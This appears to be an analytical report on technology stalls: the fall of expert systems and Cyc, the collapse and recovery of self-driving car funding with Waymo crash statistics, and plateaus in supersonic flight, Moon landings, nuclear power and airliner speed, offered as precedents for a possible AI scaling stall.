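Harmon's own explanation was a lack of demand. Brad Allen recalled that his company, Inference, was selling a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product, but the buyers were all early adopters. After trying the software, they found it too expensive or decided to do the work themselves. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take home to the Americans and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

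Doug Lenat and Friedland disagreed with Harmon and insisted that there had been a market. Both had a stake in the question, and Harmon could point out that companies had gone 30 years without asking for expert systems.

The companies that lasted longest changed their business. Inference moved into customer relations software and went public. IntelliCorp turned to object-oriented programming, a general way of organising software. Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by a former analyst, describes this as a better fit for IntelliCorp's product.

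### Rules without the AI label

The method of automating complex processes with encoded rules survived the collapse of expert systems. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the industry renamed it "business logic" in the 1990s. Harmon told the 2018 meeting that the vendors of business-rule software were all old expert system vendors, which had spent the 1990s looking for something to do next. Large conferences on business rules followed around 2008 to 2010, and companies selling software for managing office processes bought several of the vendors. By Harmon's account, the bank Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on rules.

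The customers were mostly financial companies and governments, whose procedures already existed in rulebooks. Suppose a benefits office pays a heating allowance, with these two rules:

1. IF a household's yearly income is below $20,000, THEN it qualifies.
2. IF a household qualifies and includes someone over 75, THEN it receives an extra $100.

If the legislature raises the limit to $22,000, a programmer changes one number. No specialist has to remember how they make the decision, because the rule is written in the law. Upkeep still costs money, but the office knows when a rule has changed and where to find the new version, whereas XCON's developers had to learn much of this from complaints.

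Tax software works on the same principle, and the pioneers counted TurboTax, an American program for preparing tax returns, as an exception to their generalization that expert systems sold only to businesses. Rule-based automation also became central to network security, where a firewall, for instance, checks each piece of incoming traffic against a list of rules and admits or blocks it.

Feigenbaum saw this as a quiet success, with rule-based systems absorbed into ordinary computing. In the mid-1980s, some Oracle employees attended one of his tutorials and told him they could put the whole idea inside their database. He also cited 180,000 Google results for "business rules", which is weaker evidence because it reflects how often people used the phrase, not how many inference engines they ran. He conceded that these products were not full expert systems.

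The work that survived was also the easier part of the original job. Harmon distinguished between copying procedures out of a manual and interviewing specialists about rules of thumb they had never written down, and expert systems had promised the second. Some programs did it well, and the pioneers mentioned the scheduling of Hong Kong's railways and of the port of Singapore, but these were individual projects that needed highly trained builders.

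### Cyc

Lenat spent almost 40 years on the most ambitious version of the idea, Cyc, which he started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies. According to Wolfram (2023), *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the plan was to encode knowledge about the world as statements of logic and combine them to derive conclusions. For example, given that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, the program can conclude that Socrates is mortal.

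Lenat wanted Cyc to hold the everyday knowledge that writers take for granted. In one of his early test passages, Napoleon died in 1821 and Wellington was greatly saddened. Understanding this requires knowing about death and war, and knowing that people sometimes mourn an enemy. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough of this knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

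Two problems turned out to be harder than he had expected. Searching so many statements for valid conclusions again caused a combinatorial explosion, which his team addressed with more than a thousand specialised inference programs. The statements also contradicted each other. For example, "Socrates is alive" was true in 420 BC but is false now. Cyc's developers therefore sorted statements into thousands of contexts, each of which only had to be internally consistent.

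Published figures for the size of Cyc differ. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted 100 person-years of work since 1984 and about a million hand-written statements. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a much larger figure for the work done at MCC. Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project gives totals for its 40 years.

| Source | Reported figures | What they imply |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat, up to 1995 | 100 person-years, 1 million statements | About 9 people on average, 10,000 statements per person-year |
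| Communications of the ACM, for the MCC period | 400 researchers, more than $500 million | Over $1 million per researcher |
| Liu, for 40 years | 2,000 person-years, $200 million, 30 million rules | About 50 people on average, $100,000 and 15,000 rules per person-year |

Lenat's count is incompatible with 400 researchers, who would have done 100 person-years of work in three months. The larger figures may describe the whole consortium. Lenat's figure is safer for the early years because he was in a position to know his own staffing and had no obvious reason to understate it. Liu's totals are compatible with his figure.

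These figures also offer a rough test of whether Cyc learned to learn. If it had begun to read for itself, each person-year should have yielded many times more statements than before. Subtracting Lenat's figures from Liu's leaves 29 million statements and 1,900 person-years after 1995, or about 15,000 per person-year, only about 50% more than in the first decade. Lenat and Liu may have counted statements differently, and adding statements did take less work after about 2015, but by then Cycorp was largely adding specialised knowledge for customers. According to Haigh, Lenat originally estimated that Cyc could teach itself once people had spent about 2,000 person-years writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, and by Liu's count the project has now used that much.

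Cyc stayed funded. It left MCC in 1994 as a private company, Cycorp, which won its first substantial government contract in 1996. Government agencies later supplied about half its revenue, and the rest came mostly from companies that wanted to search several databases with one query. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* describes the company as profitable, debt-free and owned by its employees. In 2016 another company, Lucid, began selling the technology. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Lucid was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, with a chain of reasoning to justify each choice. Cycorp carried on after Lenat died in 2023.

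Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. That secrecy makes it hard to judge what Cyc can do, but a company with a generally intelligent system to sell would have had good reason to demonstrate it.

Cyc is useful for thinking about AI winters because its capabilities stalled while its funding continued. Defenders of an abandoned method can usually argue that it would have succeeded if the money had lasted. Cyc pursued general intelligence through rules with four decades of steady support, though for a team of only about 50, and the expected take-off never came.

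### Expert judgement from trained networks

Other researchers made progress on the goal by giving up hand-written knowledge, as they had in speech recognition and translation. By about 1992 they had also done so for working out the grammar of sentences, a task that had seemed to require it. For example, a program seemed to need to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't in order to tell that "flies" is a verb in "Time flies like an arrow" but a noun in "Fruit flies like a banana".

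Language models have since done something similar for many other specialists' knowledge. People put legal, medical and programming questions to one program, which learned from text that specialists had already written. The developers don't need to interview a specialist for each subject, so they avoid the difficulty that the head of Fujitsu's laboratories complained of. On its own narrow subject, a good rule-based system still gives more dependable answers than a language model. Its answers are also easier to audit, because its rules correspond to identifiable pieces of knowledge and the connection strengths in a trained network do not.

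### Hybrids of language models and rules

The best argument that the method has returned rests on the need for dependable answers. A language model can read a tax form in ordinary language and pass the figures to a rule-based program, which calculates the tax exactly. It can look up facts in a knowledge graph, a store of linked statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", instead of relying on its training. It can also draft rules from a manual for people to check, which would ease the bottleneck that held back the 1980s systems.

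Some AI systems for mathematics combine a neural network with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system by rewarding it for proofs that one such program, Lean, accepted. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. The design needed both parts, because the network proposed steps and Lean provided the only reliable signal of which ones were right.

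However, language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof assistant. The problems change every year, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the trained network supplies most of the ability. XCON could do nothing without its rules, whereas a language model that loses its proof assistant or tax calculator becomes less reliable but keeps most of its skills.

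The rules in the hybrids also differ from those in expert systems. Knowledge engineers tried to extract rules of thumb from specialists. Lean's core is a small, fixed set of logical principles and contains none of a mathematician's rules of thumb about what to try next, which the hybrids learn in training. Symbolic AI has therefore returned as a valuable tool for checking and calculating, but the neural networks it assists now lead the field.

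The length of the expert systems stall depends on whether one counts the goal or the method. The goal of automating expert judgement across many subjects came within reach around 2022, some 35 years after the collapse. As a leading method and a separate industry, expert systems have been in decline for 39 years and have not recovered, so this stall is a censored case whose final length is unknown. Investors who backed rule-based systems in 1986 because they believed in automated expertise were right about the goal, but the recovery came from a method that most of them had no reason to fund.

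## Self-driving cars from 2017 to 2026: a funding collapse and a recovery

The expert systems industry never returned, but the self-driving industry collapsed and recovered within about five years. Investors put $9.7 billion into companies developing self-driving vehicles in 2021 and only $2.2 billion in 2023. In early 2026 one of them, Waymo, raised $16 billion in a single round. The rest of AI was booming throughout, so this was not an AI winter, though some journalists called it a winter. The case is useful because regulators and insurers keep detailed crash records, which help show whether the cars stopped improving when investment fell.

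### Promises with dates

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, two decades after DARPA abandoned its land vehicle. By the mid-2010s, neural networks could recognize cars and pedestrians in camera images well enough for companies to start announcing launch dates for self-driving cars. Several promised self-driving taxis, or robotaxis.

| Year | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
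| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of greater Phoenix |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they were funding to develop the software |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
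| 2017 | General Motors (GM) | Driverless taxis in several cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for rides in June 2022, in San Francisco |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Just over 500,000 trips a week in 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

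Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a data study on a Chinese business site, lists 95 dated promises about self-driving, including Ford's and GM's. Companies kept six. Musk made 78 of the 239 AI promises in the study's full list, mostly about cars and robots, so his optimism partly explains the low number kept. But the carmakers and Waymo also missed their dates.

### Why good demonstrations led to so little service

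Human drivers are hard to beat because they crash so rarely. In four American cities, they had 4.06 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, or about one every 250,000 miles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Companies testing in California had to tell the state how often a safety driver took control of the car. Waymo reported that its drivers did so about once every 5,600 miles in 2017. Most of those takeovers did not prevent a crash. But if one in ten did, then without a safety driver the cars would have crashed about once every 56,000 miles, more than four times as often as people do. A journalist on a ten-mile demonstration ride would have had about a 1 in 560 chance of seeing a takeover.

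A company that still needs a driver in each car can make its cars several times better and have nothing to sell, because a robotaxi with a paid driver costs more than an ordinary taxi. To investors, this looks much like no progress.

### The companies that left

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber stopped testing for nine months. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up that Urmson had co-founded, at a valuation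 of about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

Oreskovic wrote in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (October 2022) that the sector seemed to have lost its way. Eight days later, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and the company shifted its effort to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

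Cruise lasted longer. It had raised $2.75 billion in 2021 at a valuation of more than $30 billion, according to CryptoRank. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and officials accused the company of withholding the fact that the car had dragged her. Cruise stopped its cars across the country, and GM stopped funding the company in December 2024. By then Cruise had lost more than $10 billion, according to Huxiu.

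Other companies shrank or changed plans. *State of Robotics* (2025), a survey by the investment firm F-Prime, notes that Motional cut about 550 jobs, roughly 40% of its staff, that Aurora postponed its driverless trucks to 2025, and that Nuro turned to licensing its software.

The Uber and Cruise accidents exposed specific software faults, poor supervision at Uber and poor candour at Cruise. The accidents are evidence that those two systems were not ready, but not that self-driving had stopped improving. Argo AI closed because its owners no longer wanted to fund a product so far from profit.

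### Investment by year

F-Prime counts private investment in companies from the Americas, Europe and Israel, using the PitchBook database. The table's figures for 2019 and 2020 come from F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2024), and those for later years come from *State of Robotics* (2026).

| Year | Investment in self-driving ($ billion) | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.2 | |
| 2020 | 8.2 | |
| 2021 | 9.7 | Peak before the fall |
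| 2022 | 4.1 | |
| 2023 | 2.2 | |
| 2024 | 8.4 | Waymo received 5.6 |
| 2025 | 1.3 | Another page of the same survey gives 0.9 |
| 2026, to March | 16 | Waymo's round alone |

Investment in self-driving fell 77% in two years. Rising interest rates were hurting start-ups of all kinds, but in F-Prime's figures investment in the rest of robotics fell only about 38% over the same period. Roughly half of the fall in self-driving was therefore part of a wider slump, and the rest was specific to the sector.

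Other databases show a similar collapse and recovery but different amounts. Crunchbase, another database of private deals, recorded $12.7 billion in 2021 and $5.7 billion in 2023, a fall of 55%. For 2025, F-Prime recorded $1.3 billion, Crunchbase $5.9 billion, as reported in Kikar's *השקעות שוברות שיאים* (2026), and S&P Global $10.18 billion. S&P counts a wider range of companies, including makers of unmanned boats. F-Prime attributes its low figure to companies still spending what they had raised the year before. S&P recorded $23.26 billion in the first four months of 2026, more than in any full year since at least 2017 (Vidal and Gupta, 2026).

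The recovery in funding has mostly gone to Waymo, and for most other companies the bust has not ended. Kikar reports that investment excluding the very largest deals has stayed between $2 billion and $2.8 billion a year since 2022. By Huxiu's count, Cruise, the best-funded company of the first wave, received 23% of the money from 2016 to 2021, while Waymo received 68% from 2024 to 2026.

These databases count deals, so they miss much of what a parent company spends on its own subsidiary. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, kept expanding in 2022 and 2023, when outside investment was at its lowest.

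### Waymo's service

Waymo started slowly. After it opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020, it took more than two years to reach a million miles without anyone at the wheel.

| Year | Metropolitan areas with a public service | Paid rides per week | Driverless miles since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 10,000 (May) | 7.1 million (reported in December) |
| 2024 | 3 | 50,000 (May) | 22.2 million (June) |
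| 2025 | 5 | 250,000 (April) | 96 million (June) |
| 2026 | 15 (December) | Over 500,000 | 271.3 million (June) |

The ride figures come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and the mileage from The Verge Today, EVMagz and Waymo's online safety hub. Nearly all of these figures originate with Waymo, but California's regulator publishes its own data. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used these data to calculate that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, which makes the company's national figure believable.

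Waymo's growth has slowed. It added about 44 million driverless miles in the last quarter of 2025 and about 50 million in each of the next two. In California, weekly rides in September were 50% higher than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous peak, in April. Its cars there drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger from July to September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may be preparing to serve new areas, or cars may have been poorly distributed after a pause in freeway service.

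The cars also depend on people. Waymo's remote staff helped them 161,824 times in California that quarter, about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the quarter before.

Freeways remain a problem for Waymo. It resumed freeway rides at the end of July 2026 after stopping them for more than two months. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day an incident involved California Highway Patrol vehicles. The state then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, calling them an immediate threat to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), the company suspended commercial freeway rides in every market.

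### Are the cars safer than people?

Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare because the two groups report crashes differently. American robotaxi companies have to report even slight contact, while people often don't tell the police about a crash. Researchers therefore compare crashes that both groups are likely to report, such as those that cause injuries, and calculate how many people would have had over the same distance in the same places.

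Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the results of another, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re and based on insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its researchers read the crash reports themselves, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives their findings.

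| Study | Driverless miles | What the researchers counted | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Crashes with a suspected serious injury | 85% fewer |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes serious enough to report to the police | 68% fewer |
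| Waymo's hub, 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo's hub, 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a 68% reduction. The institute has no stake in Waymo's success, so this is the safest figure to rely on. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference is that IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most, which may be more dangerous than the city average. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but over only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. People would have had two or three crashes over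 that distance.

Waymo's 82% lower rate of injury crashes depends partly on an estimate that people don't report 32% of theirs. With that estimate, the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower, still a large gap. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because American drivers cause about one every 80 million miles and only three or four would be expected over Waymo's whole distance.

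Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles and 82% fewer after 271 million. Waymo changed its benchmark in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the cars became much safer relative to people after 2023. One reason is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. The abstract of the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than people do, but are hit from behind only 40% less often. Better software can do little about inattentive drivers behind the car. Waymo has also kept the reduction steady while moving into more cities, a gain in capability that the safety figures don't measure.

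### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Waymo was the only company to have published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a crash rate, so nobody can do the same calculation for Tesla. The system Tesla sells to private owners requires an attentive driver, so its safety figures reflect the driver and the software together. According to F-Prime, no Western operator other than Waymo had exceeded 2.4 million driverless miles as of early 2026.

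The Chinese operators are larger. The same survey lists 186 million miles for a company that works mainly in China, evidently Baidu, and 200 million for Waymo. The Chinese figure comes from company statements, and none of the safety studies above covers China. Listed companies' accounts are better evidence of the size of the business. Pony.ai, which went public in November 2024, had yearly revenue of about $96 million by late 2025 and a market value of $6.3 billion.

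### What changed in the software

Self-driving software uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to work out what is around the car. It compares this with a detailed map, predicts what everything nearby will do next, and chooses a path. It repeats these steps many times a second.

By 2017 trained neural networks already did much of the object recognition, but programmers still wrote many of the rules for choosing a path. A rule might tell the car to turn left across traffic only if the gap is longer than six seconds. The programmers would then need exceptions for an oncoming driver who flashes his lights to let the car go, for a cyclist hidden behind a van, and for a junction where a six-second gap never comes. The people who maintained XCON had the same problem, but with far fewer special cases.

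The alternative is to train a network to imitate recorded human driving. *ChauffeurNet*, a 2018 paper from Waymo, tested this idea with about 30 million examples, equivalent to some 60 days of continuous driving, and found that imitation alone was not good enough. People rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. When the network drifted slightly, it was in a situation it had hardly seen and made a larger mistake. The researchers improved it by adding artificial examples in which the car started off course and by penalising collisions during training.

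Since then companies have used trained networks for more of the prediction and planning. Tesla says it replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with such networks in 2024. The British company Wayve, which has built its system around learned driving from the start, raised about $1.5 billion in 2026. Sensors got cheaper, and the car design Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras instead of 29. Waymo still uses maps, and when it enters a new city, it first sends out cars with human drivers to map the streets.

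It is hard to credit the move from written rules to learned driving with ending the slump, although it was a change of method like the one in machine translation. It happened gradually, inside companies that were already using neural networks. If the new method had been decisive, newcomers built around it would probably lead the field. The leader is instead Waymo, the oldest project, which still uses lidar and maps, as it did at the start. Waymo had also carried paying passengers without a driver for several years before the latest learned models appeared.

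Waymo's pace of expansion is the best evidence for the other side. After opening to the public near Phoenix, the company took nearly five years to reach five metropolitan areas, then added ten in 2026. Learned models may adapt to a new city more easily than rules do, but Waymo had also raised over $20 billion since 2024, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

Patient owners mattered. Google and then Alphabet funded Waymo for 11 years before it took outside money. Elizabeth Todd, a lawyer who works on private equity deals, told Vidal and Gupta that private equity investors may not have the patience for companies "10, 15, 20 years off from being revenue generating". But having a rich owner did not guarantee that a project would continue. GM gave up on Cruise after eight years, and Ford, Volkswagen and Uber also stopped, though all three could have afforded to continue.

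### How long the stall lasted

The slump has fairly clear dates in funding and service, but it is harder to date in performance. The takeover reports are the only performance series that goes back to 2017, and each company decided for itself which takeovers to report. Waymo's average distance between takeovers rose from about 5,600 miles in 2017 to about 30,000 in 2020, then fell to about 8,000 in 2021, when the company moved most of its testing to the much busier streets of San Francisco. In 2023, at the low point for investment, its cars were carrying paying passengers there with nobody at the wheel.

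| What one counts | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investment | After the 2021 peak | 2026, the first year above it | 5 years, or 3 if 2024 is close enough |
| Investment without the largest deals | 2022 | Not yet | At least 4 years |
| Driverless taxis in several cities | 2019, the date GM promised | 2024, when Waymo served three | 5 years |
| Cars on sale that drive themselves anywhere | About 2020 | Not yet | At least 6 years |
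| Performance of the leading system | No clear start | | No stall found |

The last row applies only to Waymo. Argo AI's and Cruise's systems may have stopped improving before their owners closed them, but no public measure shows whether they did.

### How far cars can stand for general AI

Self-driving cars stalled in deployment and funding, whereas a scaling stall would be a stall in capability, so the case offers little evidence about how long it takes to restart progress that has stopped. It offers some evidence about how outsiders misjudge progress. In 2022 and 2023, many investors and journalists treated missed deadlines as a sign that the technology had failed, when the leading company was a year or two from rapid growth.

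Self-driving cars also need unusually high reliability before anyone can sell them. A language model that is right nine times out of ten can still help a programmer who checks its work, and people pay for it while it improves, so its developers are less exposed than Waymo's were to a long wait without customers. AI systems that have to act without supervision are more like self-driving cars. An AI agent that does each step correctly 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts. Companies that promise dates for fully autonomous agents could miss them, as self-driving companies missed the dates they promised in 2016.

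Driving is a narrow task, and success at it is easy to measure. Engineers could work through failures one by one towards a known target, the crash rate of human drivers. Nobody has agreed on a comparable target for most of general AI.

Advances elsewhere in AI also did much to help self-driving recover. While funding for self-driving was collapsing, the rest of the AI industry was paying for faster chips, better training methods and thousands of new engineers, all of which the car companies could use. Work on language models now supplies these resources to the rest of AI. If language models stalled, there would be no larger and faster-growing branch of the field to help them recover.

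## Technologies outside AI that stopped advancing

Self-driving cars recovered with help from a booming AI industry, but some technologies outside AI stopped advancing and have not recovered after half a century. Airliners cruise slightly slower than they did in the 1960s, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. People who expect a scaling stall to be a reprieve will want to include such cases among the precedents they use to judge it.

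A plateau here means a period of at least ten years in which the best result on a stated measure hardly improves. The choice of measure matters because a technology can stall on one and advance quickly on another.

| Technology | Measure | Last clear advance | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic passenger flight | Speed of the fastest scheduled service | Concorde, 1976, at just over twice the speed of sound | No supersonic service since 2003 |
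| Crewed flight to the Moon | Landings | Apollo 17, December 1972 | No landing for almost 54 years |
| Nuclear power in the United States | New reactors entering service | Regular additions until the 1990s | Three new reactors since 1996 |
| Ordinary airliners | Cruising speed | Boeing 707, about 525 knots | 480 to 510 knots |

### Supersonic passenger flight

Aircraft speeds were rising at an increasing rate not long before they stopped rising. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a new speed record. The average gain then jumped from 16 mph a year to 129 mph a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. Ammous's *Slowdown* (2017) dates the end of this rise to 28 July 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph. That record still stood when Ammous wrote, 41 years later.

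Airliners once seemed about to become supersonic. By 1969 airlines had placed 122 orders for Boeing's planned supersonic airliner, the 2707, but Congress cut the project's funding in 1971 and Boeing cancelled it. Britain and France finished Concorde, but only 14 went into service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France, and both airlines had retired them by the end of 2003.

One problem was noise, because an aircraft flying faster than sound drags a pressure wave along the ground, which people below hear as a boom. According to Aerocorner, the boom reaches a strip tens of miles wide for the whole cruise. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. Malaysia's objections halted a London–Singapore service after three flights. The American airline Braniff flew leased Concordes below the speed of sound between Washington and Dallas for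 17 months.

Concorde also used about seven times as much fuel per seat as Boeing's 787. According to Mental Floss, Concorde burned 46.85 pounds per mile and seated 100 passengers, while the 787 burns 18.7 pounds and can seat 291. The 787 first flew 40 years after Concorde, so the gap with ordinary airliners was smaller when Concorde entered service in 1976, but those airliners kept improving and Concorde didn't.

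People disagree about which problem was decisive. Ammous blames state control of the industry, noting that airlines ordered more than 100 Concordes and that Virgin offered to buy the fleet in 2003. Boom Supersonic, a start-up that wants to sell a successor, blames oversized, subsidised designs and the ban. In *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the company argues that a regulator worried about noise would have set a noise limit instead of a speed limit. The complaint is reasonable, though the company has an obvious commercial interest in the rule.

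Demand looks weaker than either account suggests. Pan Am and TWA, the main American customers, gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect, though they could foresee it. The ban also didn't apply over the Atlantic, Concorde's best market, yet British Airways and Air France still retired the plane. Fortune (2022) reports that they cited slumping demand and high maintenance costs. Cost and demand were probably enough to end the service, but the ban removed overland routes that might have spread the cost over a larger fleet.

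The ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. In July 2026 the FAA proposed allowing such flights if the boom raises air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds. An aircraft can meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, and this difference can bend the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. The XB-1, a test jet built by the company Boom, has already flown this way, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). But the effect disappears well below Concorde's speed, so the proposed rule would allow perhaps Mach 1.3 (1.3 times the speed of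 sound) over land.

Mondaq's *The Return Of Supersonic Flight* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target for a final rule and notes that manufacturers named the lack of a certification path as a key obstacle. American Airlines agreed in 2022 to buy 20 of Boom's planned airliners. Supersonic service should return within a decade or so of the rule if regulation was the main cause of the plateau, but the orders will lapse if the main cause was cost.

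### Crewed flight to the Moon

The United States stopped going to the Moon because it had funded the program to win a race with the Soviet Union, and it had won. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at more than 4% of federal spending and fell to about 1% by 1975. In 1970 the agency cancelled three planned landings, even though the technology worked, much of the hardware was built, and neither physics nor regulation prevented them.

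Moon landings have been hard to resume. President Kennedy set the goal of a landing in 1961, and NASA achieved it eight years later. In 2004, President George W. Bush set a goal of returning by 2020, but the government cancelled that programme in 2010. Its successor, Artemis, has cost $93 billion since 2012, and each launch costs $2 billion to $4 billion, according to Inverse's *Artemis 2028 Moon Landing Is On Track* (2026).

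Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and carried four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to go there in over 53 years. It flew late, partly because of a hydrogen leak during a fuelling rehearsal. In February NASA had also changed its plans for the next mission (Discover, *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions*, 2026). Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Artemis IV is to land in 2028, 56 years after the last crewed landing. NASA (2026) repeated that date in its update of 23 October, but Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) notes that outside experts doubt it and that China aims to land by 2030.

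NASA's managers describe part of the work as relearning. Lori Glaze, who runs its exploration programme, said the agency was trying to "bring back that capability", according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants more frequent launches so that skills "do not atrophy". Apollo also had a far larger share of the federal budget, so lost skills explain only some of the difference between eight years and 24. The plateau causes skills to be lost, and their loss makes it last longer, so a field that stops for lack of money may have to rebuild its skills as well as its funding.

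### Nuclear power in the United States and China

American utilities ordered reactors in large numbers until the early 1970s, then cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Building costs had soared, interest rates were high and electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules, which forced changes to plants already under construction. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, find that the cost of electricity from new American reactors generally doubled or tripled over the period they plot, and that forecasts of those costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

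Three U.S. reactors have entered service since 1996. Construction of Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee began in the 1970s. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

China had three reactors in 1996 and more than 50 by 2024, with over two dozen more under construction. It finished reactors of the American design used at Vogtle before the United States did, connecting four to the grid in 2018. Those also ran years late, which suggests that any first-of-a-kind reactor is hard to build. But China kept building, so its suppliers and welders got practice and the next reactors went up faster.

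The American plateau therefore resulted from high costs, which stopped the orders, and had little to do with physics. Regulation raised some of those costs, and the loss of experienced builders then kept them high. The plateau was also limited to one country, so a forecaster in 1990 who looked only at the United States would have wrongly predicted a worldwide one. A stall in AI caused by one government's rules or one country's investors could likewise be limited to that country.

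### Airliner cruising speed

The Boeing 707 cruised at about 525 knots, while today's airliners cruise at 480 to 510, according to MIT School of Engineering. Today's airliners are therefore 3% to 9% slower. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, gives fuel economy as the main reason. As an aircraft nears the speed of sound, the air over its wings exceeds that speed first. Shock waves form and drag rises steeply, so each extra knot takes more fuel than the one before. Modern engines also contribute to the lower speeds because they save fuel by moving a lot of air slowly, with up to 93% of it going around the turbine.

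Ammous compared timetables from 1969–1972 with 2017 schedules for the ten busiest American routes and found that flights took 18% longer on average in 2017. But the extra time is between 11 and 29 minutes on every route, whether the flight lasts one hour or five. Slower cruising would add more minutes to longer flights, so most of the increase must come from busier airports and more cautious timetables. Cruising speeds have stopped rising, but they have fallen only slightly.

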